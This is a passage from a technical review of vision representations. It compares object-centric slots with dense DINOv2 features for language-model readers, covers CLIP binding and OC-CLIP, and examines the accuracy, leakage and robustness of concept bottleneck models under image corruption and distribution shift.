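| Paired images and questions (NaturalBench) | 0.5% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

On OOD-CV, the reader reached 51.0% without the image, so DINOv2 added only about seven points. The close scores there are therefore weaker evidence that slots are robust to distribution shift than Singh and colleagues took them to be. With Phi-2, a smaller language model, DINOSAUR slots scored 53.9% and dense features 58.0%, so the slots provided less than half of that gain. Slots did clearly worse than dense features on SugarCrepe and NaturalBench, which require the reader to bind properties to objects.

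They also measured whether the reader relied on the right slots. For each correct answer, they identified the slots that influenced it most and calculated how well those slots' masks overlapped with the relevant objects. With Qwen2-7B, the reader using mFRESA slots answered 71.4% of these questions correctly but scored only 15.9 out of 100 on the combined measure. The score was 41.3 when they measured overlap regardless of which slots had influenced the answer. Separating the objects therefore doesn't ensure that a reader uses the relevant ones, although a slot's influence on an answer is hard to measure precisely.

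### Dense features on photographs

Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, used the same kind of training with more language models and added tests of locating objects. The results with Vicuna-7B are typical:

| Image input | Object present? (POPE) | Counting, relations, depth (CV-Bench) | Mixed questions (GQA) | Locating a described object (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 86.8 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
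| DINOSAUR slots | 82.6 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 35.5 |
| FT-Dinosaur slots | 82.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 45.1 |
| GLASS slots | 82.4 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 39.7 |
| Original DINO patches | 81.3 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

All three slot models build on DINOv2, but the patches of the older DINO encoder did better than any of them at locating objects. The largest loss is on this task, even though each slot comes with a mask that might be expected to help. The language model receives only the slot vectors, not the masks, so each vector has to encode the object's position along with everything else.

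Slots scored higher than dense features in a few cases. With Qwen2.5-3B, FT-Dinosaur scored 58.8 on distance questions, compared with 55.3 for dense features, and all three slot models did better on depth. With the smallest language model, two of the three slot models also had a higher overall score on CV-Bench.

Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison using CLIP's features to check whether the result was specific to encoders trained without text. With the 3-billion-parameter reader, dense CLIP features scored 83.7 on POPE and slots made from them scored 80.3.

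### Whether dense features already separate objects

One possible explanation is that slots separate objects poorly. Dey and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's existing features. Given the vectors x and y of two patches, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

p = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W and b are weights learned from labelled masks. For the slot models, two patches counted as the same object if they had gone to the same slot. The table shows how often each method was right on 500 COCO photographs with at least five objects:

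| Object size | Probe on DINOv2 patches | FT-Dinosaur slots | DINOSAUR slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 71.1% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Medium | 79.6% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| Small | 79.2% | 69.8% | 74.7% |

DINOv2's patches therefore contain much information about which parts belong together, especially for small objects. Changing a probe's probability threshold also makes its grouping looser or stricter, so a wheel can count as a separate object or as part of a car, whereas a slot model divides the image in only one way.

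The comparison gives the dense features an advantage, because the probe, unlike the slot models, learned from labelled masks. It shows that the patches contain the information, but a language model might not extract it as well as a probe trained to do so.

### What gets lost inside a slot

Next, Dey and colleagues kept the slot masks but replaced each slot vector with a plain average of the original DINOv2 features:

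zⱼ = (1 / |Mⱼ|) · Σ fᵢ, with the sum taken over the patches i in mask Mⱼ.

Here fᵢ is the vector of patch i and |Mⱼ| is the number of patches in the mask. The reader gets the same number of vectors and the same division of the image in both cases, so only the content of the vectors differs. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could identify an object's category from its vector:

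| Masks | Vectors | POPE | CV-Bench | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, 7 slots | Slots | 82.6 | 56.5 | 62.8% |
| DINOSAUR, 7 slots | Averages | 82.4 | 56.2 | 62.8% |
| FT-Dinosaur, 7 slots | Slots | 82.3 | 55.5 | 49.1% |
| FT-Dinosaur, 7 slots | Averages | 83.0 | 58.5 | 61.2% |
| FT-Dinosaur, 64 slots | Slots | 83.7 | 57.3 | 66.4% |
| FT-Dinosaur, 64 slots | Averages | 84.3 | 58.2 | 74.6% |
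| FT-Dinosaur, 144 slots | Slots | 83.2 | 56.9 | 68.9% |
| FT-Dinosaur, 144 slots | Averages | 84.1 | 58.7 | 77.7% |

(Dey and colleagues give two slightly different CV-Bench scores for seven FT-Dinosaur slots, 54.7 and 55.5.)

They concluded that computing slots loses more information than summarizing a region necessarily does. The results for FT-Dinosaur fit this, but DINOSAUR's slots and the averages are practically tied. DINOSAUR leaves its DINOv2 encoder unchanged, while FT-Dinosaur fine-tunes it on COCO, and the averages use the original encoder in both cases. FT-Dinosaur's slots may be worse because fine-tuning damaged the features. Singh and colleagues suggested the same explanation for FT-Dinosaur's weak results in their tests.

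If so, DINOSAUR's slots do worse mainly because they reduce hundreds of patches to seven vectors, and adding slots should help. Going from 7 to 64 slots raised FT-Dinosaur's score on CV-Bench from 55.5 to 57.3, but 144 slots brought no further gain, and its POPE score was still more than three points below that of dense features. This test puts slots at somewhat of a disadvantage, because FT-Dinosaur was trained with seven. The results for averages are stronger evidence, since even with 144 masks they also stayed below dense features. Some useful information seems to lie in differences between patches of the same region, which any average removes.

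Two further tests support the idea that slots lose information. Dey and colleagues trained a language model on the full grids of patch vectors that a slot model's decoder rebuilds from its slots. The POPE score was 82.2 with DINOSAUR's rebuilt grid and 86.8 with the original patch vectors, so giving the language model more vectors didn't recover what the slots had lost. Dey and colleagues also measured the correlation between the language model's internal vectors and an object's position. It reached about 0.25 in the later layers with dense features but stayed below 0.13 with slots.

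### Better masks and fewer distractions

Separating objects can still help. FT-Dinosaur's masks are better than DINOSAUR's, with a mean best overlap of 36.3 compared with 27.7. When both sets of masks were filled with averages of the same DINOv2 features, the better masks raised the score on CV-Bench from 56.2 to 58.5 and on POPE from 82.4 to 83.0.

This helps to explain why, in Singh and colleagues' comparison of four slot models, FT-Dinosaur had the best masks but gave the least accurate answers to general questions. Good masks and good vectors both matter, and a model can improve one while making the other worse. Scores for finding objects are therefore a poor guide to how useful the slots will be.

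Irrelevant parts of an image can also make models that use dense features less accurate at answering questions. Dey and colleagues used a detector to find the objects named in each question and blacked out everything else, much as OCCAM hides the background before CLIP classifies an object. This raised accuracy on POPE from 80.5% to 81.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.7% to 81.9% for Qwen-2.5-VL. Both models gained about one point on CV-Bench.

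The gain on POPE may be partly due to the detector. Each POPE question is about whether a certain object is present, and if the detector finds no such object, nearly the whole image turns black and "no" becomes the obvious answer. CV-Bench is less prone to this problem, so its smaller gain is probably a better estimate of how much distraction hurts performance.

To find out where the distraction arises, Dey and colleagues encoded the original and blacked-out images separately and combined vectors from the two. With Qwen-2.5-VL, using the original vectors for the relevant objects and the blacked-out ones for the background gave 81.5% on POPE, close to the full gain. The opposite combination gave 79.1%. Most of the interference therefore seems to occur when the language model processes the background vectors, after the image encoder has finished. Changing the encoder would leave this problem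 in place unless the change also limited what the language model receives.

### Why the two studies reach different answers

The experiments by Kapl and colleagues and by Dey and colleagues differ in almost every respect:

| | Kapl and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Rendered scenes with 3 to 6 objects | Photographs |
| Slot model's training images | The same rendered world | Mostly COCO photographs |
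| Reader | 2 or 5 layers, trained from scratch | Pretrained language model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Answers | Chosen from a fixed list | Written freely |
| What is new in the test | Combinations of an object's properties | New images and questions, with no combinations deliberately held out |

The last row matters most for robustness. Dey and colleagues measured how useful slots are on standard benchmarks and didn't compare accuracy before and after a controlled shift, so their results can't refute the finding that slots sometimes help with new combinations. The results do show that slots perform worse than dense features on photographs even without a shift. Slots might therefore lose less accuracy under shift and still be less accurate than dense features.

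Differences in reader strength probably explain part of the disagreement, because dense features did relatively better with stronger readers in both studies. In the rendered scenes, the slots' lead mostly vanished when the reader grew from two layers to five. On GQA, dense features' lead over DINOSAUR grew from 4.5 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to 7.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. A weak reader may benefit from having the patches already grouped, while a strong one can group them itself and use the extra detail in dense features. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, since Kapl and colleagues found that readers with 10 or 15 layers did no better than the one with five.

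The images probably matter too. A slot model trained on one rendered world sees the same few kinds of objects, and seven slots are enough for six objects and a background. Photographs contain more objects, less distinct boundaries and details that someone might ask about. The tasks also differ, since questions about rendered scenes mostly concern shape, size, material and number, which a slot can summarise. On photographs, slots lost most when the reader had to locate an object.

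Neither study varied these factors separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. An informative experiment would test a pretrained language model on held-out combinations of properties in photographs, once with slots and once with averages over the same masks.

### Binding in CLIP

CLIP also has difficulty with binding, because it compares an image and a caption through one vector each. It often fails to tell "a red square and a blue circle" from "a blue square and a red circle". Yet Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh used linear probes to recover which property belonged to which object from CLIP's vectors, so the vectors do contain this information. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) likewise reports that object information can be recovered from the image vector and the text vector separately, although CLIP fails when it has to match the two.

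Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, changed the comparison itself. Their model, OC-CLIP, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the caption into objects and relations. "A red apple to the left of a blue car" becomes "red apple", "blue car" and the relation "to the left of".
2. A text encoder turns each object and relation into its own vector.
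3. The object vectors compete for the image patches, as slots do, and each collects a slot of visual information. A few extra slots absorb whatever the caption doesn't mention.
4. The model compares each object in the caption with its slot and checks each relation against the two slots it connects.

For M objects and P relations, the similarity between an image and a caption is

[α · Σ cos(nᵢ, sᵢ) + β · Σ f(r, s_subject, s_object)] / (αM + βP),

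where nᵢ is the text vector of object i, sᵢ is its slot, f is a learned score for the relation r, and α and β are learned weights. Because f treats the subject and the object differently, swapping the apple and the car changes the score.

Ordinary slot models divide an image without information about what the user will ask. In OC-CLIP, the caption determines which objects get a slot, so the model doesn't have to choose how many slots to use or whether to treat a chair as one object or several.

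Assouel and colleagues first tested binding on rendered images of textured animals. They trained the models on 70% of the possible animal pairs and asked them to choose between the correct caption and one with the textures swapped. On animal pairs absent from training, fine-tuned CLIP chose correctly 66% of the time and OC-CLIP 98%. CLIP improved to 88% with a common remedy, which is to add many hard negatives (wrong captions that closely resemble the right ones) to the training data.

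On photographs, they fine-tuned CLIP on the same datasets and compared accuracy in choosing the right caption. The first two columns come from SugarCrepe:

| Model | Swapped properties | Swapped objects | Spatial relations (COCO-spatial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 72.4% | 63.1% | 45.6% |
| OC-CLIP with CLIP's image encoder | 87.5% | 76.6% | 86.3% |
| OC-CLIP with DINOv2 | 88.9% | 83.5% | 89.7% |

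Most of OC-CLIP's improvement probably comes from splitting the caption and comparing its objects one at a time. A different image encoder can't explain most of the gain, because the middle row uses CLIP's own. Competition between slots, the feature OC-CLIP shares with Slot Attention, isn't the main cause either. Without it, accuracy on properties fell only from 89.0% to 85.9%, still far above fine-tuned CLIP.

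The training loss also helps with relations by teaching OC-CLIP to reject versions of the caption's structure with the subject and object swapped. This closely resembles training on hard negatives. Removing this part of the loss lowered accuracy on relations from 80.5% to 72.8%. OC-CLIP also trained for 100 epochs, compared with 20 for the CLIP baseline, although the baseline didn't have to learn a new module from scratch.

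Training OC-CLIP's new binding module on a small set of captions makes the model less robust. It can be expected to work only within the vocabulary of those captions, losing much of CLIP's ability to recognise almost anything. Training everything from scratch on about 15 million image-text pairs avoids this restriction. In that setting, OC-CLIP scored 12.8 points higher than CLIP on zero-shot ImageNet classification and 12.7 points higher on swapped properties. It is unclear whether the advantage would last with the hundreds of millions of pairs that CLIP normally uses.

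A simpler method may achieve much of the same effect. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, 2026) matches short parts of the caption with the image and uses the text to choose which patches to combine. This improves binding, maintains or improves CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and adds no computation at inference.

### Slots for predicting and planning

Slots might be more useful when a model has to predict how separate objects will move. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested this with world models, which predict the results of actions. In the main task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the sequence whose predicted slots are closest to the goal's slots.

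As the slot model improved during training, the planner's success rate rose with the quality of the masks (correlation 0.96), then levelled off once the objects were well separated. The planner succeeded 74.7% of the time with a weaker slot model and 84.7% with a stronger one. The weaker setup caught up only when it was also given the agent's position and trained to predict hidden slots from the others. This agrees with the finding that better masks help a language model, although the slot vectors may have improved along with the masks.

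The evidence that slots made planning more robust is weaker, since a model with pretrained patch features and no slots also performed fairly well when objects changed colour. A third model, which learned features from scratch and summarised each image in one vector, performed badly, which again suggests that the frozen pretrained features were the main source of robustness. The slot model's remaining lead may have another cause, because it used the newer DINOv3 encoder while the patch model used DINOv2. A second task with a robot arm separated the models less clearly, since random actions succeeded 48% of the time.

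Every model failed when an object had a new shape. Even a slot that isolates the object perfectly gives the planner no information about how an unfamiliar shape will move when pushed. Held-out combinations, as in CLEVRTex, are easier because every shape appears in the training data.

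## Describing an image by named concepts

A slot is a vector without a name, so a user can't read off what it contains. A concept bottleneck model instead gives an image a score for each of several named properties, such as "red beak", and predicts the label from those scores alone. This should in principle help when the style of an image changes but its content doesn't, although many concept models pass much more information to the classifier than the names describe.

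### How a concept bottleneck model works

The model consists of two maps:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

The first map, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores c. The second, f, called the head, predicts a label y from the scores alone. The head is usually linear, meaning that for each class it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose that a model distinguishes storks from gulls by four concepts, and that a photograph shows a stork standing in water with its beak in shadow:

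| Concept | Score | Weight for stork | Weight for gull | Adds to stork | Adds to gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red beak | 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Long legs | 0.1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Webbed feet | 0.7 | −2 | 3 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| White body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The model predicts "gull" with a probability of 73%. A user who sees that the bird has long legs can set the score for long legs to 1. This changes the totals to 3.7 for "stork" and 0.2 for "gull", so the model now predicts "stork" with a probability of 97%. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

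A soft model passes scores such as 0.7 to the head, as in this example, while a hard model passes 1 if the concept seems to be present and 0 otherwise.

### Three meanings of "concept"

In the stork example, a concept is a named attribute that a person can check by looking at the picture. CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, has hand-made labels for 312 such attributes, including a blue wing and a spotted head.

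Other papers use "concept" to mean a direction or a cluster in a model's feature space. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features. This network learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each patch vector from only a few of them. Each direction counts as a concept, and a language model then describes it from the images in which it is strongest. The description is an interpretation and can be wrong.

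A concept can also be an image region that a method treats as a unit, such as a cropped wing. Agarwal and colleagues used the word in this sense when they hid groups of similar patches from CLIP to find out which groups caused its errors.

Whether a concept is a named attribute, a direction or a cluster of regions matters for robustness, because only a named attribute has a meaning that doesn't depend on the model. A direction or a cluster may combine a bird's beak with the sky behind it.

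### Getting concept scores from CLIP

Labelling attributes by hand is slow, so most recent methods use CLIP. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent each concept k by a vector vₖ. They obtain it by encoding the concept's name with CLIP's text encoder or, if labelled examples exist, by training a linear classifier to separate images with and without the concept. The score is the projection of the image vector φ(x) onto the concept vector:

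aₖ(x) = φ(x) · vₖ / ‖vₖ‖²

If both vectors have length one, this is the same cosine that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generate the concept names automatically. They ask the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove long names, near-duplicates, names too similar to the class name and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. Finally, they train a layer on top of an image encoder so that each of the layer's outputs rises and falls with CLIP's score for one concept across the images. On ImageNet, a model with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a classifier that used the same encoder's ordinary features and a similarly small number of connections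 per class.

*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) starts from images instead of words. It uses a model such as SAM 2 to cut regions out of about 50 training images per class. CLIP encodes the crops, and k-means groups them, usually into 2,048 clusters. Each cluster's centre is vₖ in the projection formula. DCBM names each cluster after the common English word whose CLIP vector is closest to the centre, but the name isn't always a useful description. For example, it named one concept for ice hockey, a game played in three periods, "thirds".

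Projection scores every concept separately, so "red beak" and "crimson bill" would both score highly for the same bird. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) makes the concepts compete by writing the image vector as a sum of only a few of them:

φ(x) = Σ wₖ vₖ + ε, with at most n of the weights wₖ different from zero.

Here ε is the part of the image vector that the chosen concepts don't capture. One way to find the weights is to pick the concept that best matches the vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains, readjusting the weights each time. Once "red beak" is in the sum, a near-synonym such as "crimson bill" matches little of what remains.

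Raw scores from different concepts are hard to compare, because some concepts match almost every image better than others do. Before the head reads them, many models therefore standardise them:

standardised score = (aₖ − mean of aₖ) / standard deviation of aₖ,

where the mean and standard deviation come from the training images. If "red beak" averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a raw score of 0.25 becomes 2.5. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, describe this step in versions of all three bottleneck models and found that it can greatly magnify small changes caused by image corruption. A standardised score also measures only whether an image matches "red beak" better than the average training image does. It doesn't establish that the beak is red.

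### Why concepts might help under distribution shift

A stork has a red beak and long legs whether it appears in a photograph, a painting or a piece of embroidery. A classifier that recognizes storks by these properties alone should therefore still work when the style changes. This requires that the concept scores track the named properties in the new style, that the concepts are enough to identify the class, and that the classification head doesn't use any other information in the scores.

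The scores don't always reflect whether the named properties are in the image. In one of Prasse and colleagues' examples, DCBM correctly recognised an ambulance, but its most important concepts included a stethoscope and an injection, neither of which was visible. CLIP places these concepts close to ambulances in its feature space, so a high score can mean only that a concept is related to what the image shows. CLIP's difficulty with binding could cause similar errors, such as a high "red beak" score for a bird with red legs and a yellow beak. A change of style can also remove the property itself, as when a stork's red beak is sketched in black and white.

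The concepts may also leave out information needed for accurate classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 70.1% accuracy for an ordinary classifier on CLIP's features. A bottleneck with 170 concepts learned from labelled images scored 52.0%, and one with 527 concepts from text scored 60.0%. They recovered most of the loss by adding a second classifier that takes the CLIP vector directly as input, which raised the text version to 69.1%. But the second classifier bypasses the bottleneck, so the argument for robustness no longer applies to the whole prediction.

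Even accurate and sufficient concepts can include spurious cues. Choi and Lim found that about 75% of ImageNet's images of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and 15% are underwater. If "beach" is one of the concepts, a head trained on these images can learn to use it. Asking GPT-3 for things commonly seen around a class makes such concepts more likely. Naming the concepts makes the problem easier to find and fix. DCBM, for example, lets the user type a word such as "stone" and removes all concepts whose vectors are close to that word's.

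### How extra information leaks through the scores

Leakage means that the concept scores contain information about the label that the true concepts don't. Suppose two species both have red beaks, so beak colour can't distinguish them. A soft model might learn to give "red beak" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second, perhaps because their usual backgrounds differ. Both scores correctly indicate a red beak, but a head with a threshold of 0.8 can use them to separate the species. If a change of style then lowers every score by 0.15, the first species falls to 0.75 and the head misclassifies it as the second.

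*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, measures leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true concept and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the red-beak example, the true concept reduces the uncertainty by nothing and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

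Simple algebra shows why CLIP-based bottlenecks are prone to leakage. If the rows of a matrix V are the concept vectors, scaled as in the projection formula, the scores are V · φ(x). A linear head with weights W then computes

W · V · φ(x),

which is just a linear classifier on CLIP's original vector. Standardisation only shifts and rescales the scores, so it doesn't change this. The CLIP encoder in Zhang and colleagues' experiments produces 512 numbers per image, while two of their ImageNet models use 4,589 concepts. With that many directions, the scores can preserve the whole vector whatever the concepts are called. Only the limit on the number of connections in the head still restricts it. Wortsman and colleagues had already found that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features can make it less robust, and a bottleneck of this kind may do the same.

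*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe their images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. A hard model scored 1.0%, but the Label-free model scored 65.3%, about the same as with the real concepts. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that it uses the meaning of its concepts. The result doesn't show that the usual concepts are meaningless, however, because Park had to turn off the filter that removes concepts the model can't represent, which would have rejected all the shuffled ones.

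Park also replaced each model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. The hard model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, as expected if it used the concepts' meaning, but the Label-free model's accuracy fell sharply.

Hard concepts reduce leakage because rounding 0.9 and 0.7 to 1 removes the difference between them. Among models trained with concept labels, switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points on Park's four datasets. When the concepts are insufficient, however, relying on the bottleneck alone can lower accuracy substantially, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes. Some models deliberately let extra information through for this reason. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) points out that this information can become misleading on unfamiliar images and remains in the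 model even after a user has corrected every concept.

### CoBalT: using concepts to rebalance the training data

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a two-stage method that uses concepts to choose training images. The final classifier never receives the concepts.

In the first stage of CoBalT, a slot model divides each image into up to four parts, each represented by a slot. CoBalT assigns each slot to the nearest vector in a small dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Each dictionary entry is a concept, meaning a cluster of slots. In Waterbirds, one cluster contained water backgrounds and another contained trees. No one has to label the backgrounds, and an image can belong to several concepts.

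In the second stage, CoBalT trains an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on whole images. To choose a training image, it picks a concept at random, then a class, and then an image of that class containing the concept. If n(c, y) is the number of images of class y with concept c, the probability of picking class y is

(1 / n(c, y))^λ / Σ (1 / n(c, y′))^λ, with the sum taken over all classes y′.

If the water concept contains 900 water birds and 100 land birds, CoBalT picks a land bird 90% of the time with λ = 1 and about 99% of the time with λ = 2, the setting for Waterbirds. The formula reverses the imbalance instead of removing it, so water no longer predicts a water bird within that concept.

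The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits in which the task is to recognise hair colour and blond men are rare. Some versions use labels for the groups in the validation data to decide when to stop training. SPARE is an earlier method that finds groups by k-means clustering early in a classifier's training, without slots:

| Method | Group labels for stopping | Waterbirds | CelebA |
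|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| CoBalT, stopped by average accuracy | No | 90.6% | 81.1% |
| CoBalT, stopped by its own inferred groups | No | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| CoBalT | Yes | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| SPARE | Yes | 89.8% | 90.3% |

CoBalT improves greatly over ordinary training, but average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 97.3% to 92.5–93.8%. The gain is much smaller on ImageNet-9 with randomly swapped backgrounds, where accuracy rises from 79.2% to about 80%.

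The concepts help by showing which combinations are rare, and rebalancing then makes the classifier rely less on the background. It's less clear that the concepts have to come from slots, since SPARE does about as well on these two datasets without slots. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues per class, CoBalT scores 80.0% and SPARE 76.9%, though CoBalT's results varied by almost three points between runs.

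Slots can only separate cues that occupy different parts of an image. Arefin and colleagues suggest that this is why CoBalT has less of an advantage on CelebA and on a set of coloured digits, where a digit's colour and shape share the same pixels. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the number of concepts. On CelebA, it was 74.4% with four dictionary entries and 88.3% with eight. On Waterbirds, using too many slots lowered it, probably because the model then split birds and backgrounds into small fragments.

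## Whether concept bottlenecks hold up under shift

Unlike CoBalT, a concept bottleneck model bases every prediction on its concepts. When the images change, this might help the model classify more of them correctly, or it might let a person see which concept score is wrong and correct it. A model can offer either benefit without the other. So far, bottlenecks built on CLIP have usually been less accurate under shift than a plain classifier on the same features. Correcting a score can help a lot, but only in some designs, and the scores often don't describe what is in the image.

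### Accuracy on corrupted images

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues tested DCBM, the Label-free model and the Post-hoc model, all with the same frozen CLIP encoder, on ImageNet and on CUB's bird species. They fitted the concepts and the heads on clean images, then corrupted the test images in ten ways, each at five strengths. Four corruptions were motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitated camera faults, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dust on the lens.

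For comparison, they fitted a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vector without any concepts. The corrupted scores below are averages over the ten corruptions at medium strength:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 41.0% |
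| Label-free | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The linear probe beats every bottleneck on both datasets, with and without corruption. On ImageNet, the probe loses 23 points under corruption and the bottlenecks lose 22 to 25, so most of their disadvantage already exists on clean images. On CUB, the bottlenecks lose 27 to 41 points, while the probe loses only 22. The bottlenecks also do worse than zero-shot CLIP in four of the six comparisons on corrupted images.

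At the highest strength, the bottlenecks' average accuracy falls to 27–35% on ImageNet and 16–29% on CUB. Gaussian noise does the most damage, reducing accuracy to 5–9% on ImageNet.

### How small changes reorder the concepts

Corruption also changes the explanations. At the highest strength, CLIP's vectors for a clean ImageNet photograph and its corrupted copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, but the top-scoring concept changed in 82% of the images for the Post-hoc model, 83% for the Label-free model and 91% for DCBM. On average, fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed in the top five. On CUB, the top concept changed in 89% to 100% of the images.

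Much of this reordering comes from standardisation, which divides each score by its usual spread. DCBM is the extreme case because it first applies a softmax, which turns its 2,048 scores into shares that add up to 1. The shares are nearly equal, at about 0.0005 each, so even a tiny change can be large compared with their usual spread.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by adding random dead pixels to a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. The top concept's share fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058, a drop of only 12%. But the usual spread of this concept's share is just 0.00003, so its standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The concept then contributed much less to the correct class, and DCBM predicted "American egret", another white bird. Motion blur reordered the photograph's concepts about as much, but DCBM still recognised the cockatoo because the concepts' combined contributions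 still favoured it.

Standardisation probably doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. In the Label-free and Post-hoc models, different weights in the linear head could cancel its effect. The linear probe, which uses no concepts, also loses about as much accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that much of the damage is already in CLIP's vector. The cosine can be 0.72 despite such damage, because it also reflects whatever CLIP's vectors for all photographs have in common. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy is lost at each stage.

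When an image is corrupted, the model still gives an explanation that looks normal, which could mislead a user. DCBM's shares always add up to 1, and their overall size and spread hardly change, so a check on those numbers would miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the order of the concepts instead. That may be difficult, because a user who has only the corrupted image doesn't know what the order should be.

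### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concepts are much more sensitive to corruption than others. For each concept k, Zhang and colleagues calculated

dₖ = average of |score on the corrupted image − score on the clean image|

over training images, all ten corruptions and all five strengths. They removed the concepts with the highest dₖ and retrained the head on clean images. To decide how many concepts to keep, they compared accuracy on corrupted training images. The gains below are in percentage points on corrupted test images:

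| Model | Concepts kept, ImageNet | Gain | Concepts kept, CUB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 1.3 | 256 of 1,024 | 9.5 |
| Label-free | 3,600 of 4,589 | 1.1 | 206 of 329 | 3.2 |
| Post-hoc | 3,600 of 4,589 | 0.7 | 84 of 112 | 1.8 |

Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the gains come from which concepts remain, not from having fewer. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the Post-hoc model on CUB, which lost 1.6 points and so gained little overall. When Zhang and colleagues left the corruption they were testing out of the ranking, the method still gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on ImageNet and 1.0 to 9.0 on CUB.

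None of the bottlenecks matches the linear probe, even after pruning. The best pruned bottleneck reaches about 54% on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 57% for the probe, and about 53% on CUB, compared with 59%.

In DCBM, a concept's stability depends partly on the image crops it comes from. Stable concepts came mostly from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and fragile ones from small, thin crops with little detail. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side, the median dₖ rose from 0.044 to 0.106. With only 200 concepts, choosing by dₖ beat a random choice by 4.7 points, and choosing the largest crops beat it by 2.5. Leaving out small crops could therefore give about half the benefit of choosing by dₖ, without corrupting any images.

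### Adapting a bottleneck to new images

A bottleneck can also adapt after deployment, using some of the new images. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes low-level shifts, such as noise, from concept-level shifts, such as a new background. Noise should not change the concept scores, because the image still shows the same things. A new background should change some scores but not the predicted class.

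A concept bottleneck can fail in three ways under these shifts. Noise may change the concept scores. The scores may correctly reflect a new background while the head still relies on the old one. Or the concept list may lack something the model needs in the new setting. In one example of a concept-level shift, Choi and colleagues found that a post-hoc concept bottleneck model lost more accuracy than zero-shot CLIP or a linear probe.

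Their method, CONDA, needs unlabelled images from the new setting but none of the original training data. It has one step for each kind of failure:

1. It adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores for each class are distributed much as they were in training.
2. It keeps these vectors fixed and adjusts the head.
3. It adds a few new concept vectors with a head of their own and trains them on the new images.

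If C stands for the adjusted concept vectors, W for their head, C′ and W′ for the added ones, φ(x) for the image vector and b for a constant, the adapted model computes

W · C · φ(x) + W′ · C′ · φ(x) + b.

Choi and colleagues report that CONDA raised the bottleneck's accuracy by up to 28%, so that it matched or slightly exceeded classifiers that use the features directly. This helps anyone who has to use a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is still a linear classifier on CLIP's vector. Other methods use unlabelled images to adapt ordinary classifiers, so the gain may come from the adaptation rather than the concepts.

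Choi and colleagues also found that the explanations fitted the new images better after adaptation. But a vector that represented "stripes" may no longer represent exactly that after CONDA moves it, and the added vectors have no names until someone interprets them. CONDA could therefore improve accuracy while making the explanations harder to check.

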